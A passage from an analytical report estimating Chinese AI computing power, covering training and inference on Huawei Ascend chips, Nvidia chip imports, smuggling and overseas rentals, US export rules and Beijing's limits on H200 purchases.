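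The evidence for post-training on Ascend is better. The Shenzhen government says a Huawei-led team post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter version of V4 on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, adjusting all its parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Much of post-training consists of having the model write answers and then scoring them, so it resembles inference more than pre-training does.

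LongCat-2.0, developed by the food-delivery company Meituan, is the strongest case for pre-training on a very large cluster. Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*, credits Huawei's chips, but Meituan hasn't named the supplier. Cunningham narrowed the possibilities using Meituan's remark that each chip had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. This rules out Huawei's 910C and 950, and suggests the 64-gigabyte 910B or a similar chip from another Chinese company.

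Meituan says the model learned from more than 35 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days. This assumes that the chips achieved 30% of their peak, as in Huawei's paper, and made progress between 40% and 75% of the time, for an average of 12% to 23% of peak over the whole run. Meituan says that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model because of a fault, which would be impressive on 50,000 chips, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

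Training LongCat took about as much computation as Pangu Ultra, which Huawei had trained on 8,192 chips a year earlier, so Meituan's achievement was coordinating six times as many chips. At the estimated speed, its cluster would take almost two years to complete the run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in the report's first example. Cunningham cites outside tests that place LongCat near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models. The newsletter China AI Dispatch says the run proves that such training is possible but doesn't prove parity.

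China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, says it trained Xing4.1-Preview entirely on Ascend chips, using Huawei's MindSpore software. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that the company livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 of the chips for three days in November. The livestream is good evidence that a large cluster was running, but it doesn't show how efficiently. Even if the model was trained on as many tokens as LongCat, it would have needed only about a third as much computation. ByteDance has also confirmed that it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, though Chi and Xu don't say which ones.

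China Telecom and Huawei adjusted Xing's design to suit the 910C, which is better at matrix work than vector work, and raised training speed by 15% to 30%. Meituan similarly adapted LongCat, moving 135 billion parameters into a lookup table of common token patterns, which takes memory but little arithmetic. Of the models listed in the table, only Pangu Ultra has a more standard design, which is similar to Meta's Llama 3 and has no separate experts. Developers may still have trouble using Ascend to train more complex designs built for Nvidia chips, as DeepSeek did with R2.

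### What a larger run would take

Cunningham also estimated what it would take to use Ascend chips to pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Assuming it was trained on 35 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken a little over 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for this, with a range of 33 to 146 days, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s might need five days. At the same rate, the 16,000 chips in the DeepSeek transcript would need about five months, with none left to serve users.

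Cunningham thinks the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computing power used in a whole development programme, and that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s could support a K3-scale programme if they were available for most of a year. That is between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so one or two companies could probably get that many, but a dozen couldn't.

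In Cunningham's model, a GB300 does eight to ten times as much useful training work as a 950DT. Nvidia's chip is only 4.5 times as fast on paper in FP8, and the rest of the gap comes from an assumption that Huawei's chips achieve about half as large a share of their peak speed. If better software removed that handicap completely, Huawei's chips would do roughly twice as much useful training work, but a GB300 would still do about 4.5 times as much as a 950DT because its hardware is faster.

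### Running models

Inference is easier than training, which needs tens of thousands of chips to work on one job for weeks. For inference, an operator can run many separate copies of a model, and a failure in one copy interrupts only the users it is serving. Inference also depends more on memory bandwidth, where the 950DT is closer to Nvidia's chips. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as a 950DT but produces about three times as many tokens in inference.

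Huawei's CANN has improved quickly at this task. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's CUDA could run them properly on the first day. When V4 came out in April 2026, CANN could too, and DeepSeek has served part of its official service on Huawei chips since then, according to Shan and colleagues. AMD's software did much worse than CANN, but AI Proem reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4 and didn't give it to American chipmakers. CUDA worked on the first day without early access.

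DeepSeek went further on December 1, 2026. It said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash and released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run the model on them. The code comes with a licence that lets anyone use or change it, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek published these figures from two hours of normal service:

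| Measurement on the Ascend 950DT | Result |
|---|---|
| Average prompt length | 98,440 tokens |
| Prompt tokens reused from earlier requests | 97.2% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Speed of each answer | 137.9 tokens a second |
| New prompt tokens processed per chip at full load | 26,030 a second |
| Revenue per chip at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan ($17.60) an hour |

The detailed figures come from *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The prompts are long because a software agent typically sends its whole history with each request. Most of that history is unchanged, so DeepSeek stores the results and reuses them. On average, only about 2,800 tokens of each prompt were new, and one chip at full load could process them in about a tenth of a second. Reuse therefore shortens the wait a lot, and a completely new document of the same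 length would take longer.

The speed of 138 tokens a second is for one user and doesn't show how many users each chip can serve at that speed, which determines the cost. The revenue figure suggests that the service can pay for itself. At 118 yuan an hour, a chip bought for 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in about three months, not counting the cost of servers, electricity and staff. But DeepSeek's chips won't always be that busy, and it is unclear whether the revenue figure covers the chips used for decode as well as those used for prefill.

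"Substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. Cunningham's estimates suggest that even a large share is possible. He estimates demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day and calculates that 16,000 Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion a day if most of them ran V4 Flash. Both totals include prompts and answers.

Huawei's chips still need considerably more electricity than Nvidia's to run a model, unless Epoch AI's figure for their power use is much too high. Cunningham estimates instead that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, but with a third of the output, it would have to draw only a third of the power. Epoch AI's forecast for the Horinger data centre implies about 1.8 kilowatts for each 950DT, including its share of the server and network, while Shan and colleagues give about 2.2 kilowatts for Nvidia's B200, including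 cooling.

### Whether heavy use will improve the software

Epoch AI describes how the shortage of Nvidia chips could help Huawei. Chinese developers have to run demanding models on Huawei's Ascend chips, which exposes slow kernels and other faults. Huawei fixes these in its CANN software and learns how to improve its next chips. Developers can then build better models, which expose further problems. Nvidia gained much of its lead through similar feedback from leading AI developers.

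DeepSeek once helped Nvidia in this way, according to a recent account by the investor and AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee. He said that Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers for technical advice, and that they suggested design changes to relieve a data-transfer bottleneck in Nvidia's chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) repeats the story and places the visit around the end of 2024. It also quotes a person close to DeepSeek as saying that working with Ascend and other Chinese chips is one of the company's priorities this year.

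Huawei may get more help from its customers than Nvidia does. Epoch AI points out that Chinese developers often publish their code and would benefit from a stronger domestic chip supply, so they may be more willing to share details of their models. DeepSeek's releases in September and December fit this prediction. Other developers can reuse its kernels, although those will help most with models like DeepSeek's.

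Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can, according to Epoch AI, and Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. A broker's note cited by 中财网 presents this division as a strategy of moving inference to Ascend chips to free more Nvidia chips for training. If developers do divide the work this way, Huawei will learn much more about inference than about large training runs, where its software most needs to improve.

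This preference is limited evidence that Huawei's software is worse, because a B300 is so much faster than a 950DT on paper that a developer would want it even if CANN were as good as CUDA. DeepInfer supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's, which shows only that DeepSeek wants to be able to use both.

Analysts disagree about how far the process has gone. Shan and Patel already call Huawei's ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028, while Epoch AI thinks the feedback has barely started. They may be emphasizing different tasks. The progress between R1 and V4.1 Flash supports Shan and Patel on inference, at least for DeepSeek's models, but the public record still supports Epoch AI on training.

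### What would settle the question

DeepSeek's next model, V5, could be the best test of whether a frontier model can be trained on Huawei chips. The company plans to train it on Ascend chips, according to unnamed industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The report doesn't say whether this includes all of pre-training.

The most useful result would be a technical paper on a leading model that went through pre-training entirely on Ascend. It would need to give the type and number of chips, the number format, the parameters used per token, the number of tokens and the total days from start to finish. Anyone could then calculate the share of peak for the whole run, including failures. Suppose that V5 used 100 billion parameters per token, learned from 40 trillion tokens and took 90 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs in FP8:

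(6 × 100 billion × 40 trillion) ÷ (50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 6%

That would be a poor result and would suggest the software was still wasting most of the chips' capacity. If the same run took 20 days, the share would be about 28%, better than Cunningham assumed for LongCat. DeepSeek could make the comparison clearer by publishing the same figures for V4, since the same engineers presumably built both models.

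For inference, an outside test would be enough. Shan and colleagues said in June that they planned to compare Huawei's chips with Nvidia's H200 and B200, using the same test software. The most informative figure would be how many tokens each chip produces per second when all the chips deliver answers to each user at the same speed.

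## How much foreign computing power still reaches Chinese firms

American-designed chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's, probably still supply about two thirds of the computing power that Chinese firms use. Nvidia sold some of these chips to China legally, and smugglers brought in others. Most of the rest are in data centres abroad, where Chinese firms rent them. Company accounts record the legal sales fairly well, but estimates of smuggling and renting vary widely.

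### Chips sold legally

ChinaTalk estimates legal purchases at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the controls began.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 2022 to 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2022 to 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
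| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | Various | 36,000 | 22,000 |

The H20s are more useful for inference. Together they have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s, and nearly three times as much as all the Huawei 910Cs ChinaTalk counted.

These figures leave out the H200, which Washington began to allow Nvidia to sell to China in December 2025. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The US has since approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips. If they were all H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output.

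Far fewer H200s have arrived. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, an article in the newsletter The Substrate, Grunewald (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by early November. That may be somewhat low. A week later, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales for a single quarter. Even at $44,000 each, the launch price of an H100, that would be about 55,000 chips, though some may not have reached China yet. On either estimate, by the time Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November, the chips had probably added less than a tenth as much computing power as Huawei will make this year.

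### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody keeps a public count of smuggled chips, so analysts have to work from court cases and journalism. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It approaches the number from two sides:

1. **Diversion.** Epoch AI lists alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e in all. It discounts these for false or exaggerated allegations and then scales up for smuggling that nobody has detected. This gives about 530,000 H100e.
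2. **Resale.** It multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass that market. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling anything from about 200 to 12,000 chips. This gives about 700,000 H100e.

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates, with more weight on diversion, where indictments give specific quantities. The combined estimate is still close to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them raises the median.

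The biggest unknown in estimating diversion is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 150,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a share of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

Other estimates are lower, though within Epoch AI's range:

| Estimate | Smuggled in 2024 (H100e) | Smuggled in 2025 (H100e) | Total to end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range of total |
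|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree mainly about 2025. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled that year were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. Each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so this share greatly affects the estimate of smuggled computing power.

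These estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives that paper's range as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Epoch AI's resale model also draws on the paper, which Grunewald wrote with one co-author.

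A single new case can change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents in response to news of the Supermicro prosecution.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two companies account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China, and indicted other employees. The case concerns about $2.5 billion of servers that reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, which equals a sixth of Huawei's 2026 output.

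The indictment alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. It gives no specific figure for other shipments to China, but alleges that most of the servers the buyer ordered went there and that the buyer couldn't have stored or used them all. This is plausible because, as Grunewald points out, the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. No court has tested the allegations yet.

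Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. The dispute is about whether it also sent chips to China. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

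Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If they are right, 111,000 H100e should be removed from Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Epoch AI's median estimate would fall by less than 111,000, because it already allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

Other reporting suggests a larger trade. According to The Information's sources, a Megaspeed executive helped arrange for other companies to move about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would be about half of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered by the end of 2025, though it is unclear how many of the 240,000 Megaspeed itself had bought. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, says its findings on diversion "almost certainly understate" the true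 volume because they cover only six months of government records.

The Megaspeed case also shows how much enforcement depends on the officials in charge. According to press reports cited by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security, and for months it delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, the US list of restricted companies. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on November 23, 2026, about two weeks after Jensen Huang's relationship with the executive became public. The Justice Department is now conducting a criminal investigation. The evidence from the failed audit was already a year old, but the scandal seems to have made inaction politically difficult.

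Seizures at borders are small by comparison. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million, in October. In both cases officials said only that the servers were going elsewhere in Asia. Together the two shipments were worth about 1% of the servers in the Supermicro case.

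### What trade statistics show

Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, found in customs records that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. They say that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, and that about $11 billion worth appears in public trade statistics for 2026 alone.

Much of the 75-fold gap comes from a difference in record-keeping. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made. If a Taiwanese factory sells a server to a buyer in Malaysia, who sends it on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. If Taiwan shipped $100 million of servers directly to China and another $7.4 billion of Taiwanese-made servers arrived through other countries, China's recorded imports from Taiwan would be 75 times Taiwan's recorded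 exports to China, whether or not any of the shipments were illegal.

The gap therefore shows that servers reach China indirectly, but not what is in them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which companies may sell to China freely. Some of the indirect trade in AI servers is legal too. Licensed H200s made in Taiwan must pass through the United States for testing, so they probably widen the gap.

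Prices are stronger evidence that AI servers are reaching China. Servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000. If ordinary servers cost $10,000 and AI servers $500,000, about 80% of the servers would have to be AI servers for the average to reach $400,000. Licensed H200s are unlikely to explain this, since the more lenient licensing policy covers only direct exports from the United States.

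*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, found a similar pattern in a narrower comparison. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's total smuggling estimate for those years.

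SemiAnalysis's 1.5 GW figure is harder to check because it comes from a private model, and outsiders can't examine how the firm decided which chips were restricted. The firm sells the model to subscribers, so it has an interest in showing that its data includes things other sources miss. Still, the figure is not implausible. That much power could run about 1.1 to 1.8 million H100e, depending on the mix of older and newer chips. The $11 billion for 2026 would buy about 620,000 H100e at the Supermicro rate, or fewer if importers declared black-market prices. Adding that to Epoch AI's 660,000 for earlier years gives about 1.3 million, which is within that range.

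China's data centres would have room for them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, puts the country's data-centre capacity at over 24 GW, so 1.5 GW would be about 6% of the total.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting probably supplies Chinese firms with more foreign computing power than either legal imports or smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates rented capacity at about 1.03 million H100e, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It started with known projects, such as a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and gave each a range of possible sizes. It then added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, and scaled up the total to account for unreported rentals.

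King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, looked for outer limits instead. The upper limit comes from subtraction:

1. Chip designers sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 to 2025.
2. About 16 million remain after removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services.
3. About 11 million remain after removing the capacity that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI developers.
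4. Sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers reduces this to about 9 million.

Chinese firms can't have rented more than that, and other customers use most of it. King's lower figure, 670,000 H100e, counts only the rentals journalists have confirmed. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median would mean Chinese firms rent about 11% of the world's rentable AI computing power, which seems high but possible, given how much of Southeast Asia's new capacity has Chinese tenants.

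The delay in sending data between countries seems to be a minor obstacle to Chinese firms using these chips for large training runs. During training, the heavy traffic is between chips in the same data centre, and the developer in China only has to send instructions and retrieve results. ChinaTalk nevertheless doubts that Chinese firms can use the chips this way because of the delay. A reader of its article suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

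Before the November rule, the IFP forecast that rented computing power would rise from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

### How much depends on Nvidia

ChinaTalk's ranges show how secure the overall conclusion is:

| Source of computing power | Low (H100e) | Median (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
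| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| Rented chips | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |

At the median estimates, foreign chips supply 68% of the total. Using Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling raises this to 70%. If every foreign source were at its low end and Chinese production at its high end, the foreign share would still be 52%. With the extremes reversed, it would be 87%. AMD's chips make up less than 1% of the total at the medians, so Chinese firms depend on Nvidia for almost all their foreign computing power.

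Other analysts reach similar results. The IFP expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of China's computing power in 2027, and Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips alone probably make up almost half. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database built from customs records, in which China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including the chips it makes itself. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 9%.

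ChinaTalk also tried to confirm its total of 2.8 million H100e by estimating demand. It calculated that China's models need at least 558,000 H100e for training and serving users, which implies a stock of 2.8 million if the whole stock is in use 20% of the time. The match depends on the 20% figure, which ChinaTalk took from conversations and ranges that others had proposed. At 40%, the same method would give 1.4 million.

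These shares cover the computing power Chinese firms had built up by about the end of 2025, when Huawei was making far fewer chips than now. Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, more than all the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count, so the foreign share would fall if imports and rentals stopped growing. The IFP expects both to keep growing unless controls tighten. It estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027.

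### First effects of the November rule

The rule requiring licences for chips that will serve large Chinese tenants affects only rented computing power, which is between a fifth and just over a third of China's total on the estimates above. Even full enforcement wouldn't remove all of that, since some renting remains legal. The rule also controls the supply of chips more directly than the renting itself. ChinaTechNews compares it to a law that licenses the sale of printing presses but doesn't regulate who may book time on them.

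The rule may therefore do more to prevent growth than to remove existing capacity. For the IFP's forecast to come true, operators would have to install an extra 1.8 million H100e abroad by the end of 2027, about twice Huawei's 2026 output, and they can't install that much without new shipments.

Suppliers had begun to pull back before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia was requiring its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, and that the black-market price of a B300 rack had jumped to $2.8 million. If the quota applies to capacity, a partner with 100,000 Blackwell chips could still rent 49,000 to Chinese customers. Under the rule, it would need a licence for the chips if it used more than about 330 of them to serve any one Chinese company.

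Then Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on November 26. The newspaper also reported that Dell and Supermicro had told buyers there that their orders wouldn't ship (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries*). It isn't clear whether the halt is temporary, but it goes further than the rule, which allows companies to apply for licences and exempts some American customers. It therefore probably also hurts buyers with no Chinese tenants.

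Cloud companies that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February to get licences, but one executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply (AIAIAI.FYI, *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries*, 2026). Banks have suspended $500 million of credit for a project linked to ByteDance (Radar Digital, *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says*, 2026). Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. Banks could keep withholding credit after shipments resume, because they lend against several years of rent and have to consider future rules as well as current ones.

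Rhodium Group has modelled what would happen if the United States closed off rentals and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. In 2027, American computing power would be 12 times what Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. If American capacity is the same in both cases, these measures would halve the computing power available to Chinese firms.

Closing only one channel would have less effect than closing them all, since buyers can turn to another. Smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in about three months in 2025, while Washington was blocking sales of the H20. The jump in black-market prices this autumn suggests that demand is shifting to smuggled chips again.

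### Records that would settle the size of rentals

Cloud companies know who pays them, so better reporting could narrow this estimate more easily than the one for smuggling. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. As far as King knows, they don't tell the US government either.

ChinaTalk calls on the Commerce Department to adopt a customer-identification rule that the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, and to make Nvidia report who uses its chips at foreign cloud companies in Southeast Asia. The reporting requirement matters because a rule for American providers alone would miss companies like Megaspeed.

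The most useful report would give the number and type of chips rented to each customer, for every quarter and data centre, and the country where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Without the parent's country, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company would look like a local firm. The report should also separate the hours a customer used from the hours it reserved, since a company may rent chips and leave them idle.

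The licence applications due by mid-February could provide the first official figures, at least for large tenants outside the United States. Even if the Commerce Department published only the total computing power in those applications, analysts could see whether 600,000 or 1.8 million H100e is closer. The total would exclude operators that dropped their Chinese customers instead of applying, so a low figure could mean either that Chinese firms never rented much or that operators had already dropped them because of the rule.

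## What Beijing's preference for domestic chips costs and gains

Beijing's import limits probably kept several hundred thousand licensed Nvidia chips out of mainland China in 2026. Their combined computing power could equal more than half of what Huawei will produce this year, but it is only a few per cent of what Nvidia will produce. The gains are harder to measure because US controls also push Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

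### Guidance and formal rules

Most of what outsiders know about the policy comes from people who told journalists what officials had said. Bloomberg, the Financial Times and Reuters reported the main steps of 2025:

| Date of report | Step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Officials urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, especially for government work | Bloomberg |
| September 2025 | The internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China | Financial Times |
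| October 2025 | Customs officers stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports | Financial Times |
| November 2025 | Officials told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30% complete | Reuters |
| November 2025 | Some local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips | Financial Times |

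None of these steps is a published national law. The clearest formal measures are two regulations on supply-chain security that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in early 2026. They prompted a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology, according to Daily Sabah's *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*. Officials can change guidance more easily than a regulation because they can tighten or relax it without an announcement.

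The electricity discounts roughly cancel the cost of the extra power that Huawei's chips need. At the Inner Mongolian price used earlier, five years of electricity costs about $5,700 per H100e for Huawei's chips and $2,300 for Nvidia's. Halving Huawei's figure brings it to about $2,900. But the saving is less than 4% of the cost of building and equipping the Horinger data centre, so the discount does more to remove an objection to Huawei's chips than to give companies a reason to switch to them.

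### The H200 in 2026

In January 2026 China agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, according to Reuters reporting cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By May the US had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but none had received any. Daily Sabah reports that Chinese companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told a Senate hearing that China's government was keeping investment "focused on their own domestic industry".

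Washington's terms also contributed to Beijing's shift. One source said that changes on the American side had partly triggered it, but did not specify the changes. Beijing also worried about tampering because the chips were required to pass through the United States.

Beijing later loosened its position slightly. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should favour Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August under case-by-case import licences. Most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

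In practice that meant Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that the city can't power so many chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story citing two people, put the number stored there at about 600,000 in early November. They would need around 0.84 GW, which is roughly a twelfth of the city's peak demand but which the mainland could easily supply.

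Reserving H200s for training makes sense, because Huawei's chips are weakest at training. But the quantities have been small. Several large companies had received about 10,000 each. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H200s would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, while all 200,000 working together would take about 15 days.

These events count against McGuire's view that Beijing refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic. Washington then offered far better chips, and Beijing still held most of them back. Beijing could have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but a commitment to self-reliance now seems the simpler explanation.

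### How much computing power Beijing turned away

The number of licensed chips that reach China is limited by the smallest of three quantities:

imports = the lowest of (chips Washington licenses, chips Nvidia can supply, chips Beijing admits)

Washington approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in January. Beijing's limit was lower than either figure, at perhaps 200,000, so for much of the year it determined how many H200s China could import.

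The table gives several estimates of the loss, counting each H200 as one H100e. The last column compares each estimate with the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

| Method | Chips kept out | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| US approvals minus about 40,000 delivered | 840,000 | 95% |
| Chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 68% |
| Ten buyers' allowances of 75,000 minus Beijing's limit of 200,000 | 550,000 | 63% |

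The first figure is probably too high. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", and some approvals may overlap. Tencent's approvals came to 150,000, exactly twice the reported limit per buyer. Since buyers can order directly from Nvidia or through a distributor, two licences may cover the same allowance.

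The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended in October, and very few had shipped before that quarter. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stored chips, or the two sources may have exaggerated. A smaller stockpile wouldn't necessarily mean a smaller loss, because companies may never have ordered chips that they expected Beijing to block.

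China gave up relatively little computing power by refusing H20s in 2025. According to Geopolitechs, Nvidia's finance chief said in August 2025 that the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in one quarter if the obstacles went away. At an assumed $12,000 each, that is 170,000 to 420,000 chips. They would provide only 25,000 to 63,000 H100e of computing power, but as much memory bandwidth as 200,000 to 500,000 H100s. The loss was therefore mainly in inference, which relies heavily on memory bandwidth. Some of the obstacles were still American at that point, so Beijing wasn't responsible for all of the loss.

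### Is the shortage self-imposed?

Beijing's limit largely determined how many H200 chips China could import in 2026. More approvals from Washington would not have increased imports while that limit stayed in place, but dropping it could have increased them by more than half a million chips.

The claim is much weaker for the shortage as a whole. Companies sought permission to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China in the six months covered by the records, and Washington approved about a quarter. Those requests probably include duplicates and applications still under review. But they leave out the chips that Chinese companies most want, because there is little point in applying for a licence that officials won't grant. One such chip, the B300, provides the computing power of about 2.3 H100e.

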